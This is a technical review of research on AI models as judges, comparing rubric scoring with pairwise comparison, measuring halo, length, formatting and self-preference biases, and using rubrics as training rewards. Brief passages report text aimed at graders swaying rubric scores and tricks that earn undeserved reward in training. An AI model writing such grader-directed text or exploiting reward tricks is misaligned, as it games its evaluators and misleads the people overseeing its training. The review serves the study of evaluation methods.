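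Such high correlations are suspicious but, as with the aviation cadets, don't prove a halo effect. The overall verdicts also raise doubts about whether the judges used their own criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues fitted the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, each β is the weight that the judge appears to give it, and ε is whatever the scores leave unexplained. They also tried a more flexible equation with squares and products of the scores. Even then, the unexplained share of the variation was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off.

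Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained variation as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may come from judges following the rubric, because the prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of question at hand. Correctness might matter most for a mathematics problem and style for a poem. A single set of weights for all 500 questions can't capture these differences, even if the judge weights the criteria sensibly for each question.

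High agreement with people on each trait doesn't show that a judge distinguishes between the traits either. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners, with scores from 12 consistent human raters. They prompted GPT-4.1 separately for each trait and for an overall score. The table shows rank correlations with the human trait scores.

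| Human score | GPT-4.1 asked for that trait | GPT-4.1 asked for an overall score | Human overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.848 | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Logicality | 0.810 | 0.921 | 0.982 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.340 | 0.910 | 0.976 |

A judge asked for overall quality predicted each of these trait scores better than a judge asked for the trait itself. This is possible because people's scores for each trait were nearly the same as their overall scores (last column), so a judge could do well by ignoring the trait and reporting general quality. The raters gave the overall score first, which may have influenced their trait scores.

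Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether judges could find a writer's relative strengths and weaknesses. They put the traits on a common scale and compared each trait's score with the essay's average. A trait counted as a weakness if its score fell below that average by at least one standard deviation of such differences. On a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes false alarms more than misses, guessing would score about 12. GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 for weaknesses and 32.0 for strengths, compared with 31.4 and 34.6 for a single human rater.

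So the model picked up some differences between traits, about as well as one human rater did. But on weaknesses in willingness to communicate, it scored only 16.4, while the human rater scored 32.8. All of these figures are somewhat inflated because Bannò and colleagues chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same essays.

### A halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli's study measured halo more directly and registered its hypotheses before collecting data. The 12 judges scored the Brazilian essays on five official criteria. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, an overall impression may have influenced both scores. The study measured halo as the average correlation between these differences from the predicted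 scores.

The model judges' halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, compared with an average of 0.15 for people. The difference just exceeded the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set for saying that models show more halo than people. But the people had scored English essays on different traits. Their 0.15 was also an average across two sets of essays, with halo close to zero on one and 0.26 on the other.

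Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score those two sets of English essays on the same traits that people had scored, and analyzed all the scores together.

| | Median model judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

In the second comparison, the people seemed to show more halo than the models. No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not originally planned and came after a reviewer criticized the first.

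The better-matched comparison may have its own bias. The human raters' halo was 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed their scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the models' scores. With 11 models and only two people per set, the estimated quality of an essay depends mostly on the models' scores. A person who likes an essay more than those scores suggest will appear to rate every trait too high, which looks like halo even if that person judged each trait carefully.

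### One criterion per call

When a model scores several criteria in one response, each score can influence those that follow. Sunkavalli tested whether scoring each criterion in a separate call would reduce this influence. Median halo across six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. The test didn't measure whether the scores became more accurate.

Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with people and found that, on instruction following, models agreed much more with experts when they answered yes-or-no questions about a response one at a time. GPT-4o's tau with the experts was 0.17 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.46 when it answered them separately. For Llama, the figures were 0.17 and 0.45. In a single call, the models leaned heavily toward answering "yes" to everything.

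Huynh and colleagues partly blame the poor single-call result on their combining rule, which weighted every question equally. But they used the same rule for both ways of asking, so it can't explain the difference between them. Neither model did better with separate questions than with one overall score, which reached 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Llama without examples.

The benefit was less consistent on essays. With separate calls, Llama's agreement was significantly better on 11 of 13 combinations of topic and trait and significantly worse on none, while GPT-4o's was better on six and worse on four. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models they compared.

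Results on RAND's biology questions suggest that checking each item in a separate call helps weaker judges most. Experts wrote 1 to 22 items for each question. Separate calls reduced error for the three smaller models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26% to 16%, but slightly increased it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With only 48 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA-ordering tasks, separate calls increased error for all five models.

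Longer instructions can also make it harder to score several traits at once. In Kucia and colleagues' six-trait dataset, Llama 3.1 70B had an average weighted kappa of 0.32 when the prompt only named the traits and 0.24 when it included full descriptions of every score level. For overall quality, the full description raised kappa from 0.53 to 0.60. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions interfere with one another. If so, scoring each trait in a separate call should keep the detail and avoid the interference.

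### How weights work in practice

Giving every criterion one point doesn't give every criterion the same influence. Suppose 98% of answers tell the dog owner to call a vet, while 50% are warm. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share p of answers meet, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)),

which is 0.14 for the advice and 0.50 for warmth. Warmth therefore creates about 3.6 times as much spread in the total scores, and most differences between answers will reflect it. The few answers that omit the advice still lose only one point. An evaluator who considers the advice essential should give it a much larger weight or fail any answer without it.

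Weights matter less when the scores for different criteria are strongly correlated. If X and Y have equal spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between Dawes's two sums, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

If correctness and style scores have a correlation of 0.93, like criterion scores on Arena-Hard Auto, a sum that doubles the weight of correctness has a correlation of 0.99 with one that doubles the weight of style. The two sums would then produce almost the same ranking. The rankings are similar because the judge has barely distinguished between the criteria, though an evaluator might take the similarity as a sign that the weights are well chosen.

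Strong correlation also makes it hard to learn weights from overall verdicts, as Feuer and colleagues' equation tries to do. With two criteria, the uncertainty in each estimated weight, expressed as a variance, grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²),

or about 7.4 at a correlation of 0.93. If correctness and style nearly always favor the same answer, the data can't show which one the judge cares about. Cao and colleagues' fitted weights did improve agreement with labels, but those labels mostly came from outside the judge being corrected. Fitting weights is most useful when an evaluator has human verdicts on answers where the criteria conflict.

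With several judges, an evaluator also has to decide how to combine their verdicts on each criterion. *Autorubric*, which is also a software framework, lets users set the weights of criteria and choose among voting rules. A criterion can pass if most judges pass it, if all of them do, or if at least one does. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each gives the right verdict 80% of the time:

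| Rule for passing | Passes when the answer meets the criterion | Passes when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Most judges | 90% | 10% |
| All judges | 51% | 0.8% |
| At least one judge | 99% | 49% |

Majority voting makes the fewest errors overall if half of the answers meet the criterion, but some errors are more harmful than others. For answers to the dog owner, an evaluator might require all three judges to agree that an answer contains no dangerous advice, and accept that some safe answers will fail. For warmth, a majority would be enough. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the unanimous rule would let dangerous answers through more often than the table shows.

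## Which format is easier to mislead

A feature of an answer misleads a judge if it changes the verdict but is irrelevant to what the judge is asked to assess. For example, a confident tone and neat formatting are irrelevant to whether the dog owner's answer is accurate. Researchers test for this by adding such features to an answer without changing its content, then checking whether the verdict changes.

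### Confident wording and human judges

In an early study of the problem, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of model outputs from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

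The researchers then told the models to write either confidently or cautiously, and carefully checked some of the answers themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in confident answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the cautious answers contained fewer. These were yes-or-no verdicts on an objective criterion, so a rubric doesn't prevent judges from being misled if they can't or don't check the facts.

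Hosking and colleagues didn't collect pairwise choices, so their study can't show which format is easier to mislead. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and choices and found some evidence that comparisons are harder to mislead. People sometimes rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. But this finding comes from reading individual examples, and the judgments were noisy. Ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, while random picks among "first", "second" and "equal" would have disagreed on 67%.

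### Adding polish to the losing answer

The evidence mostly suggests that model judges are harder to mislead when they score answers than when they compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models from 2024 (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5). Each judge compared pairs of MT-Bench answers and also scored each answer from 1 to 7. Another model, instructed not to change any facts, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate, or more polite and agreeable. The table shows how often the rewritten answer then won.

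| Added feature | Pairwise comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate wording | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Politeness and agreeableness | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were no harder to mislead. Averaged over the three features, pairwise verdicts flipped 33% of the time with the smaller Llama model and 38% with the larger one.

Some flips may be correct, because a politer answer to an open-ended question can be better. Some verdicts might also have flipped after any rewording, but the experiment had no neutral rewrite to measure this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models picked winners even when the answers' scores were close, differing by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the scores were nearly equal, the choice of winner often changed between repeated comparisons.

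Tripathi and colleagues' other experiment avoids the first problem because software could check the correct verdict. Each of 400 prompts came with three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Both answers followed all three, but one had an added feature such as assertiveness. The judges were told to assess only formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Separate scores tied 85–93% of the time, while pairwise comparison did so only 2–7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

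That test was easy for scoring because two perfect answers can both get full marks. In a harder version, one of the two answers broke one, two or all three instructions. Both formats usually identified the better answer when neither answer had extra polish. When the worse answer was more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scoring's accuracy barely changed.

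This weakness can also distort model rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

### Robust or just unresponsive

Scores that rarely change may be robust, or they may miss real differences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset and 1,131 pairs of ordinary MT-Bench answers. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks impressive but departs from the instruction.

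They also tested a hybrid called PRePair. The judge analyzes each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses before comparing the answers. The table shows how often each method matched human labels with judges from 2023 and 2024.

| Judge | Adversarial: compare | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: hybrid | Ordinary: compare | Ordinary: score | Ordinary: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
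| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 51.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 52.3% | 69.5% |

Scoring was better on the adversarial pairs, but its advantage shrank from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. Comparing was better on the ordinary pairs, by 5 to 17 points. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, because the judges gave whole-number scores on the ordinary pairs, and such scores often tie. On the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues calculated finer scores from the probabilities the model assigned to each number.

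The hybrid mostly combined the strengths of the two formats, though it gained almost nothing with GPT-4o. Its advantage seems to come from keeping the answers apart. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, its accuracy on adversarial pairs was 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for the hybrid.

The judges often chose the worse answer after accurately describing its weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts whose explanations they read. A few of the human labels are debatable, though. For an article reporting that spinach can increase intelligence, the witty headline labeled "correct" asks whether spinach is "Just Another Leafy Green", while the one labeled "wrong" states the finding with a pun.

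Rubric verdicts can be unresponsive to whether an answer meets the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The model's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some pairs may not have been true opposites, because a model wrote them, but a judge this unresponsive would look very robust in a distraction test.

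### Length and formatting with newer judges

Two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about length bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare MT-Bench answers. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, so they conclude that length bias is now small.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The table shows the share of verdicts favoring the padded or formatted answer minus the share favoring the other one, so 0 means no bias.

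| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik's result is better evidence about bias than a correlation from ordinary pairs because the content stayed the same. In ordinary pairs, longer answers may also be better or worse, and that difference in quality could cancel a length bias and leave a correlation near zero. But 50 pairs are too few to establish the small preferences of GPT-4o and Claude.

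Better readability explains only part of the preference for Markdown. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

Neither study had judges score answers one at a time, so neither shows whether pairwise comparison is still easier to mislead. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest the gap may be smaller with stronger judges.

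### How answers mislead rubric graders

Style can influence a rubric score when the criteria reward it. If a rubric for the dog owner's question includes "uses clear headings", a dangerous answer can earn a point for its layout. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested preferences based on rubric verdicts by keeping the better answer concise and making the worse one longer or adding Markdown to it. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety questions. Looking at alternative answers while writing the rubric reduced the problem, apparently by discouraging unnecessary criteria about style.

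Judges can also favor their own writing when checking objective criteria. In the April 2026 study *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 12 models judged their own and one another's work on formatting instructions and software tests. The study divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures by unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passed 3% of its own failures and 2% of the others' would have a ratio of 1.5.

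On the software tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio compares two fairly small error rates. On the formatting instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1.

Self-preference also affected final scores on HealthBench. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more prone to self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

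Self-preference was still much weaker with rubrics than with pairwise comparison, at least among the open models the study tested in both formats. One possible reason is that a judge recognizes its own writing more easily next to another model's. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

Scoring may be easier to mislead than preference judgment when an answer contains text aimed at the grader instead of the user. Nagl cites one study in which such instructions swayed rubric-based graders in 57% of attempts on average, and another in which adversarial phrases affected pairwise ranking less than absolute scoring. Perhaps a phrase that pushes a score upward has less effect when the judge can also compare the answer with a normal one.

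### One pair of answers, two questions

The rule of thumb is to use pairwise comparison for tone and persuasiveness, yet Tripathi and colleagues misled pairwise judges by changing just those qualities. For the agreeable version, they asked for courtesy, thoughtfulness and encouragement, which could also reasonably describe warmth. Judges who see two answers together easily notice such differences, which helps when they are judging tone or persuasiveness but harms their judgment of other qualities.

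The dog owner's two original answers, one warm but wrong and one cold but right, show the difference.

| Question | Correct verdict | Should warmth count? |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is warmer? | The warm one | Yes, it is the whole question |
| Which answer is more accurate? | The cold one | No |
| Which answer is better overall? | The cold one, given the danger | Yes, but less than safety |

An evaluator can check whether warmth is affecting the accuracy score by removing the sympathy from a warm answer without changing its advice. Only the warmth score should change. This test is harder to apply to an overall preference, which can reasonably change when the warmth does.

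When an evaluator is judging which answer a pet owner is more likely to follow, confident wording is part of what they want to measure. But a persuasive answer isn't better if it persuades her not to call a vet when she should. The evaluator could compare the answers on persuasiveness and score their accuracy separately, without letting one make up for the other.

Naming the criterion in the prompt doesn't always keep judges from being misled. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to assess only formatting and ignore length, but the judges still favored the polished answers in pairwise comparisons. These results support the advice to score objective criteria directly. They don't test the advice about subjective criteria, because nobody asked the judges which answer was warmer while varying something irrelevant to warmth, such as Markdown.

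### Countermeasures with measured effects

Soumik measured how several changes to a pairwise prompt affected agreement with human labels. The table shows the average change across the five judges, in percentage points, with the range in parentheses.

| Change | Ordinary pairs (MT-Bench) | Adversarial pairs (LLMBar) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders and call disagreements ties | +2.1 (+0.7 to +4.7) | −6.1 (−11.1 to −1.5) |
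| Score five criteria before choosing | +1.0 (−1.0 to +2.2) | −1.4 (−8.0 to +2.0) |
| Reason step by step before choosing | +2.2 (+0.2 to +7.2) | +4.6 (0 to +13.0) |
| All three together | +4.7 (−0.5 to +11.5) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.0) |

Swapping the order lowered accuracy on the adversarial pairs largely because of the tie rule. One answer in each of those pairs is clearly better, so a tie always counts as wrong, even if the judge picked the better answer in one of the two orders. An evaluator who needs a winner could send these ties to another judge.

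Swapping the order of the answers is still valuable because some judges have a strong position bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, the first answer's win rate was within 1 percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 19 points away from 50% for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also highly repeatable, so repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed the bias. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this bias.

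In Soumik's tests, step-by-step reasoning was the only change that never lowered agreement. It also reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 with Claude Sonnet 4. But in Jeong and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 85.9% to 83.1%, so its benefit depends on the judge and the prompt. None of Soumik's methods reduced the preference for padding across all the judges.

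A ranking can also correct for length after the votes are in. One way is to add length to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + β(Lᵢ − Lⱼ).

Here s is a system's strength on a logarithmic scale, L is the length of its answer, and β is the estimated effect of length. If two systems are equally strong and β is 0.2 per 100 words, the one whose answers are 200 words longer would win 60% of the votes, but the model would give both the same estimated strength.

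This correction assumes that length has no value. If the extra 200 words tell the dog owner which symptoms to watch for, the correction may remove credit the answer earned. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French chatbot comparison site, notes the same problem in earlier work on LMArena, a similar site. Adjusting for length and Markdown changed LMArena's ranking, but the data couldn't show whether style had biased the votes or reflected better answers. Reversing the difference in length, as Yang and colleagues did with legal answers, can provide more direct evidence.

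## Training models on rubrics and on preferences

A judge that is easy to mislead does more harm in training than in evaluation. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick that earns an undeserved high score. An evaluator who grades one answer per question will see the trick on 1% of questions. If a training run samples 16 answers per question, at least one will contain the trick on 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of questions, and each undeserved reward will make the model more likely to repeat it. A format that works well for evaluation may therefore fail as a source of rewards.

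### From verdicts to rewards

Developers usually train on preferences in two steps. They first collect many pairs of answers with a winner picked by a person or a model, and fit a reward model that gives each answer a number. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, describe the standard version, which uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(chosen answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers the reward model gives the chosen and rejected answers. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If it gives the dog owner's cold answer a 2 and the warm one a 1, it predicts that people will choose the cold one 73% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high numbers. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs.

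A rubric needs no fitting, because a judge can check the criteria and the weighted score can serve as the reward. Many recent studies use a training method called GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four answers to the dog owner score 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, their advantages are −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. If all four got full marks, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

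### Checklists against a reward model

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared training on rubrics with training on preferences across a mixture of objective and subjective tasks. They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had Qwen2.5-72B write a weighted checklist for each. The same model scored two answers on every item, with help from a program when code could check the item. They then used the answer with the higher total as the preferred one in direct preference optimization.

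For comparison, they used a leading reward model, Skywork-27B, to choose the preferred answers. They also had the 72B judge score each answer without a checklist. The table shows how each method changed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Reward model | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: all instructions followed | 72.5% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 72.6% |
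| FollowBench: all constraints met | 71.4% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1% | 82.0% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| Arena-Hard: win rate | 51.3% | 55.1% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| AlpacaEval: win rate | 33.5% | 44.8% | 28.8% | 36.2% |

Checklists did best on all of the first three tests, which check stated requirements, and the reward model did best on the last two, in which a model judge picks the better of two answers. Each training signal was therefore strongest on the tests most similar to it. Adjusting for length cut the reward model's lead on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 4.4, so about half of that lead was associated with longer answers.

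The last two columns use the same judge, so most of the difference between them must come from the checklist. Some of it comes from the programs, since checklist training without them scored 73.8% on FollowBench. The gains also depended on the starting model. With a version of Qwen that had no earlier instruction training, checklist training did no better on FollowBench than imitating answers from the chatbot conversations.

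Skywork predicted the winners in RewardBench, a collection of labeled pairs, much better than the checklists did. On reasoning questions, it was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the checklists. But training on Skywork's choices made the model worse at following instructions, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to what a model will learn from a judge.

### Rubrics against overall scores

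In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. These tasks are mostly objective. The researchers mainly compared rubrics with an overall score from 1 to 10, not with preferences, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both. Training with the best rubric method gave results up to 31% better than training with the overall score on HealthBench, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which favors a model trained on them, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence that the model learned something general.

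The best method did not add up separate verdicts. It showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score out of ten, which fits RAND's finding that whole rubrics usually beat split ones. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and varied what the judge could see:

| Help given to the judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
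| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced 7.8 of the 12 points separating the best result from the worst. Much of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and a rubric is only one way to do that.

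The weights mattered less than the choice of criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. This resembles Dawes's finding that equal weights work well once someone has picked the right variables.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

A bad rubric can make a model judge answers less accurately than it would with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small models to pick the better of two answers, then gave them rubrics that the untrained versions of the same models had written. Average accuracy on four tests fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3-8B but rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3-8B.

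These averages combine large gains and large losses. On 300 difficult pairs for which a model had written both good and bad rubrics, the bad ones lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points and the good ones raised it by 8 to 14. The grading method produced some of that gap, because GPT-5 had graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to ignore misleading ones. They used the judge's choices to train a chatbot and compared it with one trained using a judge without rubrics. The chatbot trained with rubrics had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, at 25.0% versus 19.0% for Tulu and 40.9% versus 38.2% for Qwen. Both judges compared answers in pairs, so this result supports adding criteria to comparisons but doesn't show that scores should replace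 comparisons.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found even greater harm from careless rubrics. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 55.6% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions. That fell to 42.9% when it used criteria it had written from the prompt alone.

Their remedy, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), starts by showing the rubric writer eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the writer splits it into two narrower ones. For the dog owner, "tells her to call a vet" might become "tells her to call now" and "tells her to call even if the dog seems well". RRD discards criteria that overlap or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's, then repeats the process until it finds few new criteria. Discarding criteria that favor the weak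 model could remove a good one if that model is more cautious or concise.

RRD also reduces the weight of correlated criteria, using

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**,

where Σ is the table of covariances between the criteria and **1** is a list of ones. Suppose two warmth items have a correlation of 0.8, an accuracy item is unrelated to both, and all three vary equally. Each warmth item gets a weight of 1/√1.8 ≈ 0.75 and accuracy gets 1, so the rubric counts warmth about one and a half times instead of twice. With the full method, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 73.3%.

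### The same judge with both signals

Shen and colleagues also trained two models on 4,000 everyday prompts. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge throughout, either giving direct preferences or checking rubric criteria. The "ordinary rubrics" in the table are those GPT-4o wrote after seeing sample answers, without RRD.

| Model and test | Before training | Preferences | Ordinary rubrics | RRD rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
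| Qwen3-4B, general tasks | 77.9% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general tasks | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, difficult medical conversations | 55.9% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difficult medical conversations | 37.1% | 44.1% | 47.2% | 49.3% |

Ordinary rubrics beat preferences by 0.6 to 3.1 points, and RRD beat preferences by 4.3 to 5.2. Judge quality can't explain these gaps, but GPT-4o helped write the rubrics, which may have contributed. Both tests again score answers with written criteria, which favors rubric training. The paper's headline gain of up to 160% is growth in RRD's own training reward, so it is weak evidence of how much the answers improved.

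### Comparing answers on each criterion

*Open Rubric System* comes closest to turning the rule of thumb into a reward. It checks requirements such as word count on each answer alone. For other qualities, the judge notes how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and gives a verdict v on each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward is

R = (w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) + γ × (checks passed − checks failed),

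where γ sets how much the checks count. The judge compares every answer in a group with one randomly chosen member of it. Sixteen answers therefore need 15 comparisons instead of 120, and the resulting rewards can't form a cycle.

A survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study in which combining rewards from exact checks on closed problems and rubrics on open questions worked better than using either alone.

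The *Open Rubric System* team trained the same 235-billion-parameter model on the same data with three different rewards:

| Test | Reward model | Rubric scores | Comparison by criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
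| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

With the same judge, comparing answers criterion by criterion produced an average 1.9 points higher than scoring them did. But the judge could also tailor the criteria to each pair, which may explain some of the gain. Nearly three-quarters of the total improvement over the reward model came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing, and a model can get better at that without writing any better itself.

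Emotional intelligence is the most subjective ability in the table, and the reward model did best on it. The differences are at most one point, so they could easily be due to chance. The paper also presents selected examples, not reader ratings, in which the model trained by comparison expresses emotions and opinions more freely than the reward-model version.

### Using comparisons to find new criteria

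Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, express the cost of missing criteria as a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can push training in the wrong direction:

‖g − g′‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × (total weight of the missing criteria).

Here g is the change the full set of criteria would make to the model, and g′ is the change the incomplete rubric makes. The square root measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit.

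The OnlineRubrics method looks for missing criteria throughout training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. If a model began advising the dog owner to make her dog vomit with salt, o3-mini could catch the problem by comparing that answer with an earlier one, provided that it recognized the danger.

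Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of prompts with human-written rubrics. The first three columns show the results of training on everyday requests, which include both objective and subjective tasks. The last column shows the results of training on expert science and mathematics problems, which are largely objective.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
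|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Judge's overall score | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from comparisons | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The best-known result is a gain of more than 8 points over fixed human rubrics on AlpacaEval, which shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for answer length. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions. Still, criteria drawn from comparisons did better than criteria drawn from single answers on every test, so comparing answers seems useful for discovering what a rubric should contain, even when a judge then scores each answer alone.

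### How models exploit each signal

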